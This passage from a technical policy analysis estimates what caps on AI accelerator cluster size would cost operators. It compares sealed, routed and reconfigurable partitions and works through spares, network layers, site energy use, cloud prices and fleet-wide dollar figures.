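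If each node needs four hours of maintenance a month, a pool of 1,250 nodes would have about seven out of service at any time, or 0.6%. A 16-node cluster that updates one node at a time would be a node short for 64 hours a month, about 9% of the time. The cluster does not necessarily need a third spare for this. With two spares and a failure rate of 2%, at least one spare is free 96% of the time, so the operator can usually wait until one is free. Updates to the cluster's own switches are harder, because they can stop all 16 nodes at once. A routed partition lets the operator move inference elsewhere first, while a sealed cluster has to shut down.

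### Failures and leftover capacity

Failures also interact with the packing of jobs. Shou and colleagues give an example with a model that needs groups of 16 GPUs joined by the fastest links. If two 32-GPU domains each have one failed GPU, each can hold only one group and wastes 15 GPUs, for a total of 30. A single 64-GPU domain with two failed GPUs can hold three groups and wastes 14. In general, a domain of $D$ GPUs with $x$ failures wastes a share

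$$\frac{(D-x) \bmod g}{D}$$

when every group needs $g$ GPUs.

Shou and colleagues simulated groups of 32 GPUs using failures recorded over 160 days. Racks of 72 GPUs wasted 9.67% of their capacity, and Google's 64-chip cubes wasted 10.30%. InfinitePOD, the design they propose, wasted 0.44%. It puts a small optical switch in each network connector so that neighboring nodes can bypass a failed one.

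The racks and cubes lost similar amounts of capacity for different reasons. A rack of 72 GPUs has 8 left over even when nothing is broken, and the first failures often cause no further loss because those 8 take over. A cube of 64 chips holds exactly two groups of 32, so a single failed four-chip node leaves room for only one group and idles 28 healthy chips.

A cap of 128 accelerators fits jobs of 64 or 128 with none left over, until a node breaks. A cap of 144 would allow 18 nodes. If each node were down 2% of the time, at least 16 would be working 99.5% of the time, so the operator could promise customers the full 128 accelerators. The drawback for a regulator is that someone could use all 144 for a slightly larger training run, unless the hardware kept the two spare nodes disconnected until they were needed.

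### Fewer interruptions in small jobs

Small jobs fail less often. Kokolis and colleagues found that jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, while jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours. They projected 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 GPUs. According to *MCCL* (2026), the first failure on 100,000 GPUs would probably come in under half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average.

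More frequent failures mean more time spent saving and repeating work. *SPARe* (2026) quotes a formula for the best interval between saves,

$$T_c = T_s + \sqrt{T_s^2 + 2T_s(T_f + T_r)},$$

where $T_s$ is the time to save, $T_f$ the time between failures and $T_r$ the time to restart. Suppose saving takes one minute and restarting takes ten. A 1,024-GPU job that fails every 7.9 hours should save every 32 minutes, and it loses about 9% of its time to saving, restarting and repeating lost work. *SPARe* cites the finding by Kokolis and colleagues that, above 32 GPUs, the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. A 128-GPU job would then fail every 2.6 days and lose under 3%. If a cap forced the larger job to shrink to 128 GPUs, it would use about 6% fewer GPU-hours.

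Better recovery software reduces this gain. With ByteRobust, a three-month training job on 9,600 GPUs was productive up to 97% of the time. Also, most of the largest jobs are training runs that the cap would stop, so their reliability doesn't affect the cost of permitted work.

Separate clusters can also limit how far a fault spreads. Zu and colleagues say Google chose blocks of 16 servers partly to limit how many machines one failure affects. At ByteDance, one failed switch can disable 32 machines, or 512 GPUs. If each capped cluster had its own switches, such a failure would stop at most 128 accelerators. But a broken node in a large pool already interrupts only the jobs that use it, so a cap mainly helps when shared equipment fails. If a sealed cluster has only one switch and that switch fails, the cluster loses all its capacity, including its spare machines.

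## Costs that every separate cluster must pay, and costs that fall

A cluster that a cap cuts off from its neighbors needs its own switch, and what else it needs depends on whether the clusters can stay in the same building. If the operator cuts the fast links inside one large building, the clusters still share its power supply, cooling and staff. If the operator has to move the clusters to hundreds of small sites, each site needs its own, which costs far more. None of the proposals described earlier requires such a move, and the draft treaty would instead gather small clusters into bigger facilities.

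### Equipment that each cluster must duplicate

In NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a standard design for large clusters, the basic unit is 72 servers with 576 GPUs. An example management rack for one unit holds network switches, management servers, storage arrays and appliances that control the network. The outline of an earlier edition (NVIDIA, 2025) lists four separate networks: one for computing, one for fast storage and two for management.

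Clusters in one building could share some of this. A command to start a job is a few kilobytes, so a central scheduler could run hundreds of clusters over even the slowest proposed link. Routine monitoring also needs little bandwidth. If each accelerator reports 100 eight-byte readings every ten seconds, a cluster of 128 sends about 10 KB/s, which is 8% of Scher and Thiergart's limit.

Storage is harder to share. In DeepSeek's training cluster, every eight-GPU server has a 400 Gb/s network card just for storage, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). If capped clusters all shared one such network, the 16 servers in each could exchange up to 800 GB/s with the rest of the building, and the cap would be useless. Each cluster therefore needs its own storage, or a slow, filtered connection to a shared system.

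To estimate the cost per accelerator, suppose that one unit of item $j$ costs $c_j$ and can serve up to $k_j$ accelerators. A cluster of $K$ then pays

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j c_j \left\lceil \frac{K}{k_j} \right\rceil$$

for each accelerator, where the brackets mean rounding up. If one unit of every item is enough for the whole cluster, this is just $F/K$, where $F$ is the total fixed cost of a cluster. An uncapped fleet has these costs as well, but spreads them over larger groups. If $K_0$ accelerators share one set of equipment there, the cap adds

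$$F\left(\frac{1}{K} - \frac{1}{K_0}\right)$$

per accelerator.

Here is an example with made-up prices:

| Item in each cluster | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two gateways that carry requests and enforce the bandwidth limit | $40,000 |
| Three management servers, which also control the network | $45,000 |
| 150 TB of storage for models and software, at $300 per TB | $45,000 |
| Monitoring equipment, seals, installation and a first inspection | $70,000 |
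| Total ($F$) | $200,000 |

Suppose also that an accelerator costs $40,000 with its share of the server, and that $K_0$ is 576, as in NVIDIA's design. The extra cost then depends on the cap as follows:

| Cap (accelerators) | Extra fixed cost per accelerator | Share of $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $24,700 | 62% |
| 16 | $12,200 | 30% |
| 64 | $2,800 | 7% |
| 128 | $1,200 | 3% |
| 256 | $430 | 1% |
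| 512 | $40 | 0.1% |

The top two rows overstate the overhead, because nobody would buy three management servers for one node. With a cap of 8, the node's own processors and disks could do most of the management work. But something still has to enforce the limit at every cluster boundary, and there are sixteen times as many boundaries at $K = 8$ as at $K = 128$.

Storing model copies costs relatively little. In a cluster of 128 accelerators, the 150 TB comes to 1.2 TB per accelerator, or $350 at the assumed price, which is well worth paying to avoid loading times of days or weeks.

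Separate clusters could need more storage for training data. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes an older DeepSeek cluster with about 1,250 GPU servers and nearly 200 storage servers. At that ratio, 16 GPU servers need 2.6 storage servers. Rounding up to three adds 17% to the number of storage servers, but these are much cheaper than GPU servers. A dataset that the whole building used to share also needs a separate copy in each cluster that trains on it.

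Some fixed costs recur, such as supervising Scher and Thiergart's periods of normal speed every 48 hours. If each visit takes 15 minutes of an inspector's time at $100 an hour, supervising a cluster costs about $4,600 a year, or $36 per accelerator at a cap of 128 and $570 at a cap of 8. Supervision would cost less if one inspector could watch many clusters at once, or if it were done with remote cameras. An analyst should count this cost whether the operator or the government pays it.

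### Fewer layers of switches

Small clusters also have cheaper networks. A switch with $P$ ports can connect $P$ accelerators on its own. To connect more, the operator uses half of the ports for accelerators and the other half for links to a second layer of switches, and a still larger cluster needs a third layer. In a network that gives every accelerator full bandwidth to every other, the number of switches per accelerator is

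$$\frac{2L-1}{P},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Two layers therefore need three times as many switches per accelerator as one layer, and three layers need five times as many.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates the cost of several networks built from 64-port switches. The figures for two and three layers in this table come from that paper:

| Layers | Largest cluster | Switches per 64 accelerators | Cost per accelerator |
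|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | About $1,300 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 3 | $4,390 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 5 | $7,500 |

The one-layer figure is an extrapolation. Each added layer requires two more switches per 64 accelerators and one more link per accelerator. The third layer adds $3,110, and subtracting that from the two-layer price gives about $1,300. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the top layer of a big network has the longest cables and so costs more than the layer below it.

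A cluster of 128 GPUs can use just one layer of switches, even though a 64-port switch is too small to connect them all. The operator connects four GPUs from each of the 16 servers to one switch and the other four to a second. Data moves between the two sets of GPUs inside a server, as in the Juniper layout. With eight switches, one for each GPU position, this arrangement could reach 512 GPUs. The port counts in NVIDIA's design imply newer switches with 144 ports, so a single one could connect all 128 GPUs.

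On these figures, a cap of 128 would save $3,100 per accelerator compared with a two-layer network and $6,200 compared with a three-layer one. Those savings are about 8% and 16% of the price of a $40,000 accelerator. The share could be higher, since *RailX* (2025), which proposes a cheaper design for very large clusters, puts the added cost of the scale-out network at 21.9%. The saving from using one layer instead of two would exceed the extra fixed costs in the example for any cap above about 58 accelerators.

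DeepSeek has already partly divided a cluster to avoid a third network layer. The *Fire-Flyer* cluster of 10,000 A100s was too big for one two-layer network, so DeepSeek built two zones of about 600 GPU servers each and joined them with a limited number of links. The paper gives this network a relative price of 350, compared with 600 for three full layers, a saving of 42%. The links were still fast enough for a job that used every node to run efficiently. A cap would have to forbid that, so this example supports the estimate of the saving but is not evidence of how much a strict boundary would lose.

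Newer networks have fewer layers to remove. In *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, Araujo, Chow and colleagues describe the network design that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. The design splits each 800 Gb/s network card into eight 100 Gb/s connections and runs eight parallel networks. Each switch has 512 slower ports instead of 64 fast ones, so two layers can reach 131,072 GPUs. This needs two thirds as many optical parts and three fifths as many switches as a three-layer network. For an operator that builds this way, a cap between 512 and 131,072 GPUs would not remove a layer, but a cap of 512 or less would.

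Not all of this saving should count against the cost of permitted work. Operators buy full bandwidth across tens of thousands of GPUs largely for the training runs that a cap would stop. Without those runs, an uncapped operator might buy a cheaper network with less bandwidth between distant servers. Some would leave out the computing network for pure inference, an option NVIDIA lists for another design. A fair comparison would give the uncapped fleet the network that permitted work alone justifies. That network would not be the cheapest possible, because a pool relies on being able to place jobs flexibly, and Araujo and colleagues say they want full bandwidth partly to make placing jobs simpler. The saving from a cap therefore lies between zero and the figures above.

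In an existing data center, the operator has already paid for the switches. Cutting the links recovers only the resale value of the surplus equipment, and the operator must also buy new equipment to enforce the limit.

The smaller network also uses less power and responds a little faster. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) assumes an average of 700 watts for a 64-port InfiniBand switch, the kind that DeepSeek used. That is 11 watts per GPU with one layer of switches and 33 watts with two. A rack of four B300 servers in NVIDIA's design draws about 56 kilowatts, or 1,750 watts per GPU, so removing a layer saves a little over 1% of the electricity, not counting the optical parts. In DeepSeek's measurements, a small message took 2.8 microseconds between servers on the same InfiniBand switch and 3.7 microseconds between servers on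 different ones. The shorter delay would help inference with models that span several servers.

### Dispersing the chips over many small sites

A fleet of 100,000 accelerators split into separate sites of 128 would need 782 sites. Each site would fill about five racks and draw roughly 224 kilowatts, based on the power draw of NVIDIA's B300 servers.

Engineers measure the energy overhead of a site by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total electricity the site uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.5 means that cooling, power conversion and lighting take another half a kilowatt-hour for every kilowatt-hour of computing. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) gives averages for 681 data centers:

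| Power capacity of the computing equipment | Average PUE |
|---|---|
| 100–500 kW | 1.63 |
| 500–1,000 kW | 1.64 |
| 1–2 MW | 1.55 |
| 2–10 MW | 1.47 |
| Above 10 MW | 1.21 |

A site with 128 accelerators falls in the smallest class. By these averages, it would use 35% more electricity than a site above 10 megawatts to do the same computing. At full power and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference is about $515 per accelerator per year. Over five years, that is about $2,600, or 6% of the accelerator's assumed price.

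That probably overstates what a new small site would waste. According to the Commission's study, large data centers are often younger and more professionally managed, so part of the gap comes from the age of the buildings rather than their size. But many sites in the smallest class reported voluntarily and are probably better than average for their size. The data are also patchy, since about a third of the data centers in the EU had reported and only 77% of those gave figures that passed all the checks. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (September 2026) found that a later round of reporting still had serious problems.

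American figures show the same pattern, though they come from simulations rather than metered data. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assumes that backup power systems in small server rooms deliver 77% to 85% of the electricity they take in, compared with 90% to 99% at hyperscale sites, the giant data centers of the largest internet companies. These losses alone would add 18% to 30% to a small room's electricity use and 1% to 11% to a hyperscale site's. The laboratory attributes most of the fall in the national average PUE, from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023, to the move toward larger data centers.

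The laboratory's newer *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the average PUE in 2024 was 1.145 for sites that serve AI equipment and 1.45 for all American data centers. But its model places every accelerator in a hyperscale site or a large colocation center, where many companies rent space for their machines, so there is no American estimate for an AI site of 128 accelerators. The small rooms in the model average under 150 square feet, and *Shining a Light on Small Data Centers in the U.S.* (Ganeshalingam, Shehabi and Desroches, 2017) describes such rooms as often makeshift. A purpose-built site with modern liquid cooling should have a much lower PUE than these rooms.

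Staff could cost more than electricity. Keeping one technician on site around the clock takes about five people. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost $3,900 per accelerator per year at a site with 128 accelerators, or a tenth of each accelerator's price. To avoid that expense, a sensible operator would leave most sites unattended and send someone when a machine broke, but repairs would then take longer and each cluster would need more spare nodes.

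Older estimates of large savings from size are a poor guide to accelerators today, because software now does much of the administrators' work and the chips, which cost the same wherever they are, make up far more of the total cost. *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), an early and influential paper on cloud computing, used figures from 2006 to compare a data center of about 1,000 servers with one of about 50,000. Network bandwidth cost about seven times as much in the smaller one, and storage nearly six times as much. One administrator looked after about 140 servers there, compared with more than 1,000 in the larger one.

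If a government wanted the chips dispersed, an operator could keep some of the advantages of size by renting rooms in large colocation centers. Each cluster would be in a different building but would share a large site's cooling, power and guards with other tenants.

### Prices in isolated cloud regions

Cloud companies already sell computing from regions that they keep apart from their others, and the prices in these regions might indicate what separation costs. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, runs two such regions in the United States, called GovCloud, for government agencies and regulated industries. In January 2026 it opened the European Sovereign Cloud, which AWS says is separate and independent from its other regions.

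Since June 2026, according to AWS (2026), GovCloud customers have been able to reserve GPUs in advance, in clusters of 1 to 64 servers. With eight GPUs per server, the biggest reservation is 512 GPUs, so a cap of 512 would not rule out any size on offer. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, a list due for revision in October 2026, allows a direct comparison of prices per GPU-hour:

| Chip | Cheaper | Dearer | Difference |
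|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $12.36 in ordinary US regions | $12.87 in GovCloud | 4% |
| B300 | $14.04 in ordinary US regions | $14.63 in GovCloud | 4% |
| H100 | $4.72 in London or Tokyo | $5.19 in Virginia or Oregon | 10% |
| H100 in Ohio | $3.93 in March 2025 | $5.19 in 2026 | 32% |

GovCloud's premium on GPUs is smaller than the price difference between two ordinary regions, and much smaller than the change in one chip's price in one place over about a year and a half. AWS says it sets these prices according to supply and demand.

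For general computing, GovCloud looks more expensive. CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-East)* puts a standard basket of servers in that region at 17.8% above the cheapest AWS region. But ordinary regions also cost more than the cheapest one, and nine of the 36 regions cost even more than GovCloud (US-East).

The European comparison depends largely on the exchange rate. tecRacer's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) compared six services with AWS's ordinary region in Frankfurt and found all of them about 15% more expensive in the Sovereign Cloud. One small server cost €36.26 a month there and $36.74 in Frankfurt. The premium appears only when the euros are converted to dollars, at about $1.16 per euro, and it would vanish if the euro fell to $1.01. Another comparison, by european.cloud, found the Sovereign Cloud slightly cheaper for three services and could not explain the disagreement.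 It may have left out the currency conversion, which would give that result, but this is only a guess. tecRacer could not compare GPU prices because the Sovereign Cloud had no GPUs at launch.

AWS does not publish a breakdown of these premiums, so any division of them into isolation, compliance, staffing and market power is partly guesswork. The square-root rule gives a rough estimate of isolation's share. If a region with an average demand of 1,250 nodes left a fleet with ten times that demand, it would need about 4% more nodes per unit of demand, because it would have to hold its own headroom. That could explain the whole premium on GovCloud's GPUs, but the match may be a coincidence, since AWS does not disclose the size of GovCloud's GPU fleet.

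GovCloud's premium is the same percentage, 4.17%, on both the B200 and the more expensive B300, which looks more like a pricing rule than a tally of costs. Extra guards, audits and background checks should add a similar number of dollars to every server, which would be a smaller percentage of the B300's price. Staffing and compliance do cost something, though. For example, AWS lets only employees who live in the EU run the Sovereign Cloud day to day, and is gradually restricting those jobs to EU citizens.

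Market power could raise or lower the premium. An agency that must use an isolated region has few suppliers to choose from, while a very large customer can bargain. AWS offers private prices in the Sovereign Cloud to eligible customers who make a commitment, so the biggest buyers may not pay the list price.

None of these premiums can be used to estimate the cost of a cap on cluster size, because an isolated region still pools all its machines and a job there can span hundreds of them. In the terms used earlier, the region is a sealed partition with a very large $K$. Prices also don't reflect what is unavailable in an isolated region. According to CloudPrice, GovCloud's eastern region offers only 561 of the 1,424 server types that AWS sells, and a customer who needs one of the others has to redesign the work or run it elsewhere.

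## Combining the losses into one estimate

With no market price for a cap, an operator has to build the estimate from its parts. Packing, headroom and spares each leave only a share of the fleet usable, so the number of accelerators the operator needs is

$$N_K = \frac{D}{u_{\text{pack}}\,u_{\text{head}}\,u_{\text{spare}}} + L.$$

Here $D$ is the number of accelerators that permitted work keeps busy in the busiest hour, and each $u$ is the share left after one kind of loss. $L$ is the number of accelerators the operator must add for low-priority work that can no longer run on idle machines. The same formula without a cap gives $N_0$, and the two together give $c(K)$.

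Fixed costs such as gateways and inspections are measured in dollars rather than accelerators. If they add a fraction $\varphi$ to the price of each accelerator, the capped fleet costs as much as $N_K(1+\varphi)$ ordinary accelerators.

### One idle node, several uses

Multiplying the shares overstates the loss, and adding up the idle nodes overstates it more. A node held free for a surge in demand can also replace a broken one, because surges and breakdowns rarely peak at the same time.

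A sealed cluster of 16 nodes needs about 6.25 free nodes for headroom and 2 for spares. Adding them leaves 7.75 nodes for work, and multiplying the two shares leaves 8.5. But breakdowns are independent of demand, so their variances add, and one reserve can cover both. For a cluster of $n$ nodes,

$$(1-p)\,n = R + \beta\sqrt{vR + p(1-p)\,n}.$$

As before, $p$ is the share of nodes out of service, $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations of headroom, and $R$ is the average demand that the cluster can carry. The new term, $v$, is the average job size in nodes, weighted by the work each job does, because large jobs make demand more variable. With one-node jobs, $p$ at 2% and $\beta$ at 2, the cluster can carry an average of 9.4 nodes of work. An operator that added the two reserves together would buy 22% more machines than it needed.

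Low-priority jobs can run on the same idle nodes between surges, as long as the operator can stop them quickly. $L$ is therefore zero unless a rule keeps that work out of clusters that serve live traffic. Nodes left empty by packing gaps can also serve as spares. A 16-node cluster running two 48-accelerator jobs has four nodes left over, more than the two spares it needs.

### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

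Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 nodes, exactly enough for its permitted work without a cap. The fleet has ten chip models that cannot replace one another, with 1,250 nodes of each. A cap of 128 accelerators splits each model's nodes into 79 clusters, a cap of 512 into 20, and a cap of 4,096 into 3, with the last cluster only partly filled in each case. No job uses more than 64 accelerators, so the same work can run under all three caps.

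| Input | Favorable | Central | Unfavorable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chip models | 10 | 10 | 10 | Assumed; Alibaba has about a dozen, in unequal numbers |
| Headroom, in standard deviations | 2 | 2 | 2 | Assumed |
| Nodes out of service | 2% | 2% | 2% | Failure rate measured at Meta; three-day repairs assumed |
| Work in jobs of 48 or 64 accelerators, half of each | 0% | 25% | 50% | Assumed |
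| Size of all other jobs | One node | One node | One node | Assumed |
| Correlation between clusters' surges | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Assumed |
| Packing gaps that small jobs leave empty | None | Half | All | Assumed |
| Packing loss that remains after redrawing boundaries | None | Half | All | Assumed |
| Average high-priority work, as a share of the fleet | 68% | 68% | 68% | Measured at Alibaba |
| Average low-priority work, as a share of the fleet | 25% | 25% | 25% | Measured at Alibaba |
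| Low-priority work allowed in sealed live clusters | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the rule |

The central figure of 25% for multi-node jobs is probably too high for Alibaba and too low for a company that serves only very large models. Training takes 19.5% of Alibaba's GPU-hours. Li and colleagues report that serving models with prompts processed and answers generated on different GPUs takes up to 12,000 GPUs a day, or 8% of the fleet. Together, training and this kind of serving come to about 27%, but many of the jobs fit on one node.

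With the central inputs, $v$ is 2.5. A single pool of 1,250 nodes can carry work equal to 89.5% of its capacity, while sealed clusters can carry 44.7% at a cap of 128, 65.8% at 512 and 85.1% at 4,096. Dividing 89.5 by 44.7 gives 2.0, so the sealed fleet at a cap of 128 needs twice as many machines as the single pool to carry the same work.

In a routed partition, all the clusters share their headroom, and only the multi-node jobs lose capacity. A 16-node cluster holds two 48-accelerator jobs with a quarter of its nodes left over. It can hold two 64-accelerator jobs, but only one when a node breaks. If small jobs left all these gaps empty, the multi-node jobs would need 22% more machines at a cap of 128 accelerators, 6% more at 512 and 0.4% more at 4,096. If small jobs filled half the gaps, the loss would halve. Multi-node jobs are a quarter of the work, so the whole fleet would then need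 2.7% more machines at a cap of 128.

These are the extra accelerators that the operator would need, on top of the original 100,000:

| Partition | Cap | Favorable | Central | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 128 | 22,000 | 100,000 | 164,000 |
| Sealed | 512 | 11,000 | 36,000 | 74,000 |
| Sealed | 4,096 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 34,000 |
| Routed | 128 | 0 | 2,700 | 11,000 |
| Routed | 512 | 0 | 700 | 7,000 |
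| Routed | 4,096 | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Reconfigurable | 128 | 0 | 1,400 | 11,000 |
| Reconfigurable | 512 | 0 | 400 | 7,000 |
| Reconfigurable | 4,096 | 0 | Under 50 | 200 |

One figure in the table, the unfavorable routed loss for a cap of 512, does not come from the model. The model gives 3,000, but the table uses the result of Alibaba's locality test, in which switch boundaries at 256 to 512 GPUs stranded about 7% of the company's H20s for 128-GPU jobs. The true loss is unlikely to be higher than 7%, since smaller jobs could have used those GPUs.

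The sealed figures at 128 are the roughest because two 64-accelerator jobs fill a cluster of that size, and the square-root rule was not designed for so few jobs. A real operator would probably let large jobs wait longer before buying a second fleet, so some of the loss would take the form of delay.

The central routed figures depend mostly on the guess that small jobs fill half the gaps. Pairing one 48-accelerator job with one 64-accelerator job would nearly achieve that at a cap of 128, because the pair takes 14 of the 16 nodes and leaves two spare. However, Alibaba's method for placing large jobs under as few switches as possible is optimal only for one job at a time. Li and colleagues call placing many at once an open challenge and give no figure for the method's total benefit. If the operator also had to keep separate headroom for large and small jobs, it would need about 3% more machines.

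The routed figures for a cap of 4,096 show almost no loss, partly because every job in the example is tiny compared with the cluster. An operator with that cap would also run jobs of 2,048 or 4,096 accelerators, which would be as hard to place as jobs of 64 or 128 are under the smallest cap. A job that needs a whole 128-accelerator cluster takes 35% more machines than it would in a pool, if no other jobs fill the clusters that have a broken node.

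Fixed costs would add about 3% to the price of each accelerator at a cap of 128 and almost nothing at the larger caps. Including them raises the central estimate of the routed cost at 128 from 2.7% to about 6%. In a new building, the simpler network could save up to 8%, enough to offset that entire cost.

### Which choice matters most

Starting from sealed clusters of 128 with the central inputs, each row of this table makes the change shown and leaves everything else alone:

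| Change | Extra accelerators |
|---|---|
| No change | 100,000 |
| Raise the cap to 512 | 36,000 |
| Raise the cap to 4,096 | 5,000 |
| Put multi-node jobs in clusters of 512 and keep the rest at 128 | 58,000 |
| Allow routing for half of the work | 51,000 |
| Allow routing for 90% of the work | 12,000 |
| Allow routing for all of it | 2,700 |
| Allow routing and supervised redrawing | 1,400 |
| Assume that all jobs fit on one node | 57,000 |
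| Assume a correlation of 0.3 between clusters' surges | 32,000 |
| Keep low-priority work out of live clusters | 127,000 |

Allowing all the work to be routed between clusters saves slightly more capacity than raising the cap 32-fold, and it undermines the cap's purpose far less. Routing doesn't increase the size of the largest possible training run, because no job can span two clusters. A higher cap does. Scaling up the draft treaty's arithmetic for 16 H100s shows that a cluster of 128 would take about 91 days to reach the treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations, a cluster of 512 would take 23 days, and a cluster of 4,096 would take less than three.

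The rows for partial routing somewhat overstate the losses because they treat the sealed and routed parts as separate fleets. Tsitsiklis and Xu's results suggest that even a small shared part can relieve the rest of the fleet if it takes the overflow.

Mixing cluster sizes reduces the number of extra machines in both kinds of partition. If the clusters are sealed, moving the multi-node jobs to clusters of 512 cuts the extra machines from 100,000 to 58,000. If the operator can route work between clusters, the same move cuts them from 2,700 to about 700, the same reduction as a cap of 512 for the whole fleet. About a quarter of the fleet would have to be in the larger clusters, which a regulator could watch more closely.

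Supervised redrawing adds little once routing is allowed. In the central case it saves 1,300 machines, or 1.3% of the fleet, while Google's optical switches account for up to 5% of a system's total cost. The equipment would pay for itself only if large jobs were common and the operator could redraw boundaries at short notice. The median job at Alibaba runs for five hours, so an operator who could redraw boundaries only every 48 hours could not adjust them for most jobs, but could still replace nodes that need long repairs.

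In a sealed partition, the correlation between customers' surges matters more than any of these design details, but no public source measures it well. An operator could calculate it from its own hourly records in an afternoon, and the result would narrow the range for sealed clusters more than any refinement of the formulas.

### The cost in money

The H100 is the easiest chip to price because so many companies rent it out. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 per GPU-hour for actual deals with smaller AI cloud companies in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows a similar $2.82 for an index that combines market prices with contract surveys. Large cloud companies charge more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists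 AWS's prepaid capacity at $5.97.

At $2.74 an hour, one accelerator costs about $24,000 a year. The extra machines for the 100,000-accelerator fleet would then cost these amounts each year, with the favorable and unfavorable cases in brackets:

| Partition | Cap of 128 | Cap of 512 | Cap of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | $2.4 billion ($530 million–$3.9 billion) | $860 million ($260 million–$1.8 billion) | $120 million ($50 million–$820 million) |
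| Routed | $65 million ($0–$260 million) | $17 million ($0–$170 million) | $1 million ($0–$5 million) |
| Reconfigurable | $34 million ($0–$260 million) | $10 million ($0–$170 million) | Under $1 million ($0–$5 million) |

Using the price of a newer chip, the B300, would multiply every figure in the table by four. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts that price at $10.85 an hour in late November. But the B300 also does several times as much work, so an operator would need fewer of them for the same demand.

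Rental prices are also changing. SemiAnalysis' index for the H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, though by then on-demand H100s were sold out. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose over 2026 while token prices fell sharply, so an operator would have trouble passing the cost of extra machines on to customers. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. In such a market an operator could probably find 2,700 more accelerators easily, but today's price would not indicate what operators would pay if they all tried to double their fleets at once.

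A rental price includes electricity, staff and the owner's profit, so it overstates what an extra idle machine costs a company that owns its fleet. The purchase price is a better figure to compare with capital spending. Assume, for illustration, that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026.

Assume also that half of it, $370 billion, buys accelerators and their servers, and that all of them do permitted work. Applying the central percentages from the example gives a rough idea of what a cap would add to a year's purchases:

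| Partition and cap | Extra machines | Added spending | Share of $740 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed, 128 | 2.7% | $10 billion | 1.4% |
| Routed, 512 | 0.7% | $3 billion | 0.4% |
| Sealed, 4,096 | 5% | $19 billion | 2.5% |
| Sealed, 512 | 36% | $133 billion | 18% |
| Sealed, 128 | 100% | $370 billion | 50% |

These amounts are probably too high, because some of the money is spent on chips for training runs that a cap would stop. They also leave out the buildings and power for the extra machines, which would matter a lot for sealed clusters of 128 and very little for routed ones.

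### Whether caps are cheap

Sarbakysh and Moskvin claim that bandwidth limits are cheap, but they count only the software, which they expect engineers to deploy in a couple of person-weeks with no capital expense. They also point out that copies of a model do not need to exchange data, which supports a broader claim that a cap is cheap. That claim mostly holds under a routed partition. Even a cap of 128 would require under 3% more machines in the central estimate.

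Sealing clusters off from each other can waste capacity even when they exchange no data. Two copies of a model may need fewer machines if they share a queue of requests, so the provider would need more machines to handle the same load after separating them.

Some of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's advice would push a routed partition in that direction. They recommend fitting each cluster's limit closely to its declared work, including how many requests it receives and how much content it produces. A cluster whose limit is only a little above its normal traffic cannot take much overflow from a busy neighbor. A regulator could avoid this by giving all clusters that do similar work the same limit, high enough for any of them at full load.

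Scher and Thiergart are more guarded. They expect no substantial cost to text inference or smaller training runs if regulators set the limits well and update them, but they warn that poor limits would make inference less efficient. They also list the costs of inspectors and physical security, such as a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) around each pod. If a cage cost $100,000, it would add about $780 per accelerator at a cap of 128, or 2% of an accelerator's assumed price.

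Scher and Thiergart concede that blocking images and other large outputs would be costly. If image requests make up a tenth of demand and the operator may serve them only in designated pods, the fleet splits into two pools with separate headroom and needs about 2% more machines. If the rules allow no image pods, the operator loses that tenth of demand, and extra machines can't recover it. So they are right that text inference would cost little more under a routed partition and that a badly drawn rule could do real harm. Their design also lets a regulator change a limit that turns out to be wrong, which would be much harder with pods fixed at the factory.

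Operators who object to a cap have good evidence in Alibaba's locality test, which shows that cluster boundaries strand capacity even in the routed case. But the test suggests problems only for jobs close to the cap, and much of Alibaba's fleet runs single-node inference. Either redrawing boundaries quickly or having a few larger clusters would answer most of the objection.

Whether 3% is cheap depends partly on scale. Li and colleagues say that even a 1% change in utilization substantially affects Alibaba's operations, and $65 million a year is a lot of money for the operator of the example fleet. But the same cap would cost about 37 times as much if the clusters were sealed.
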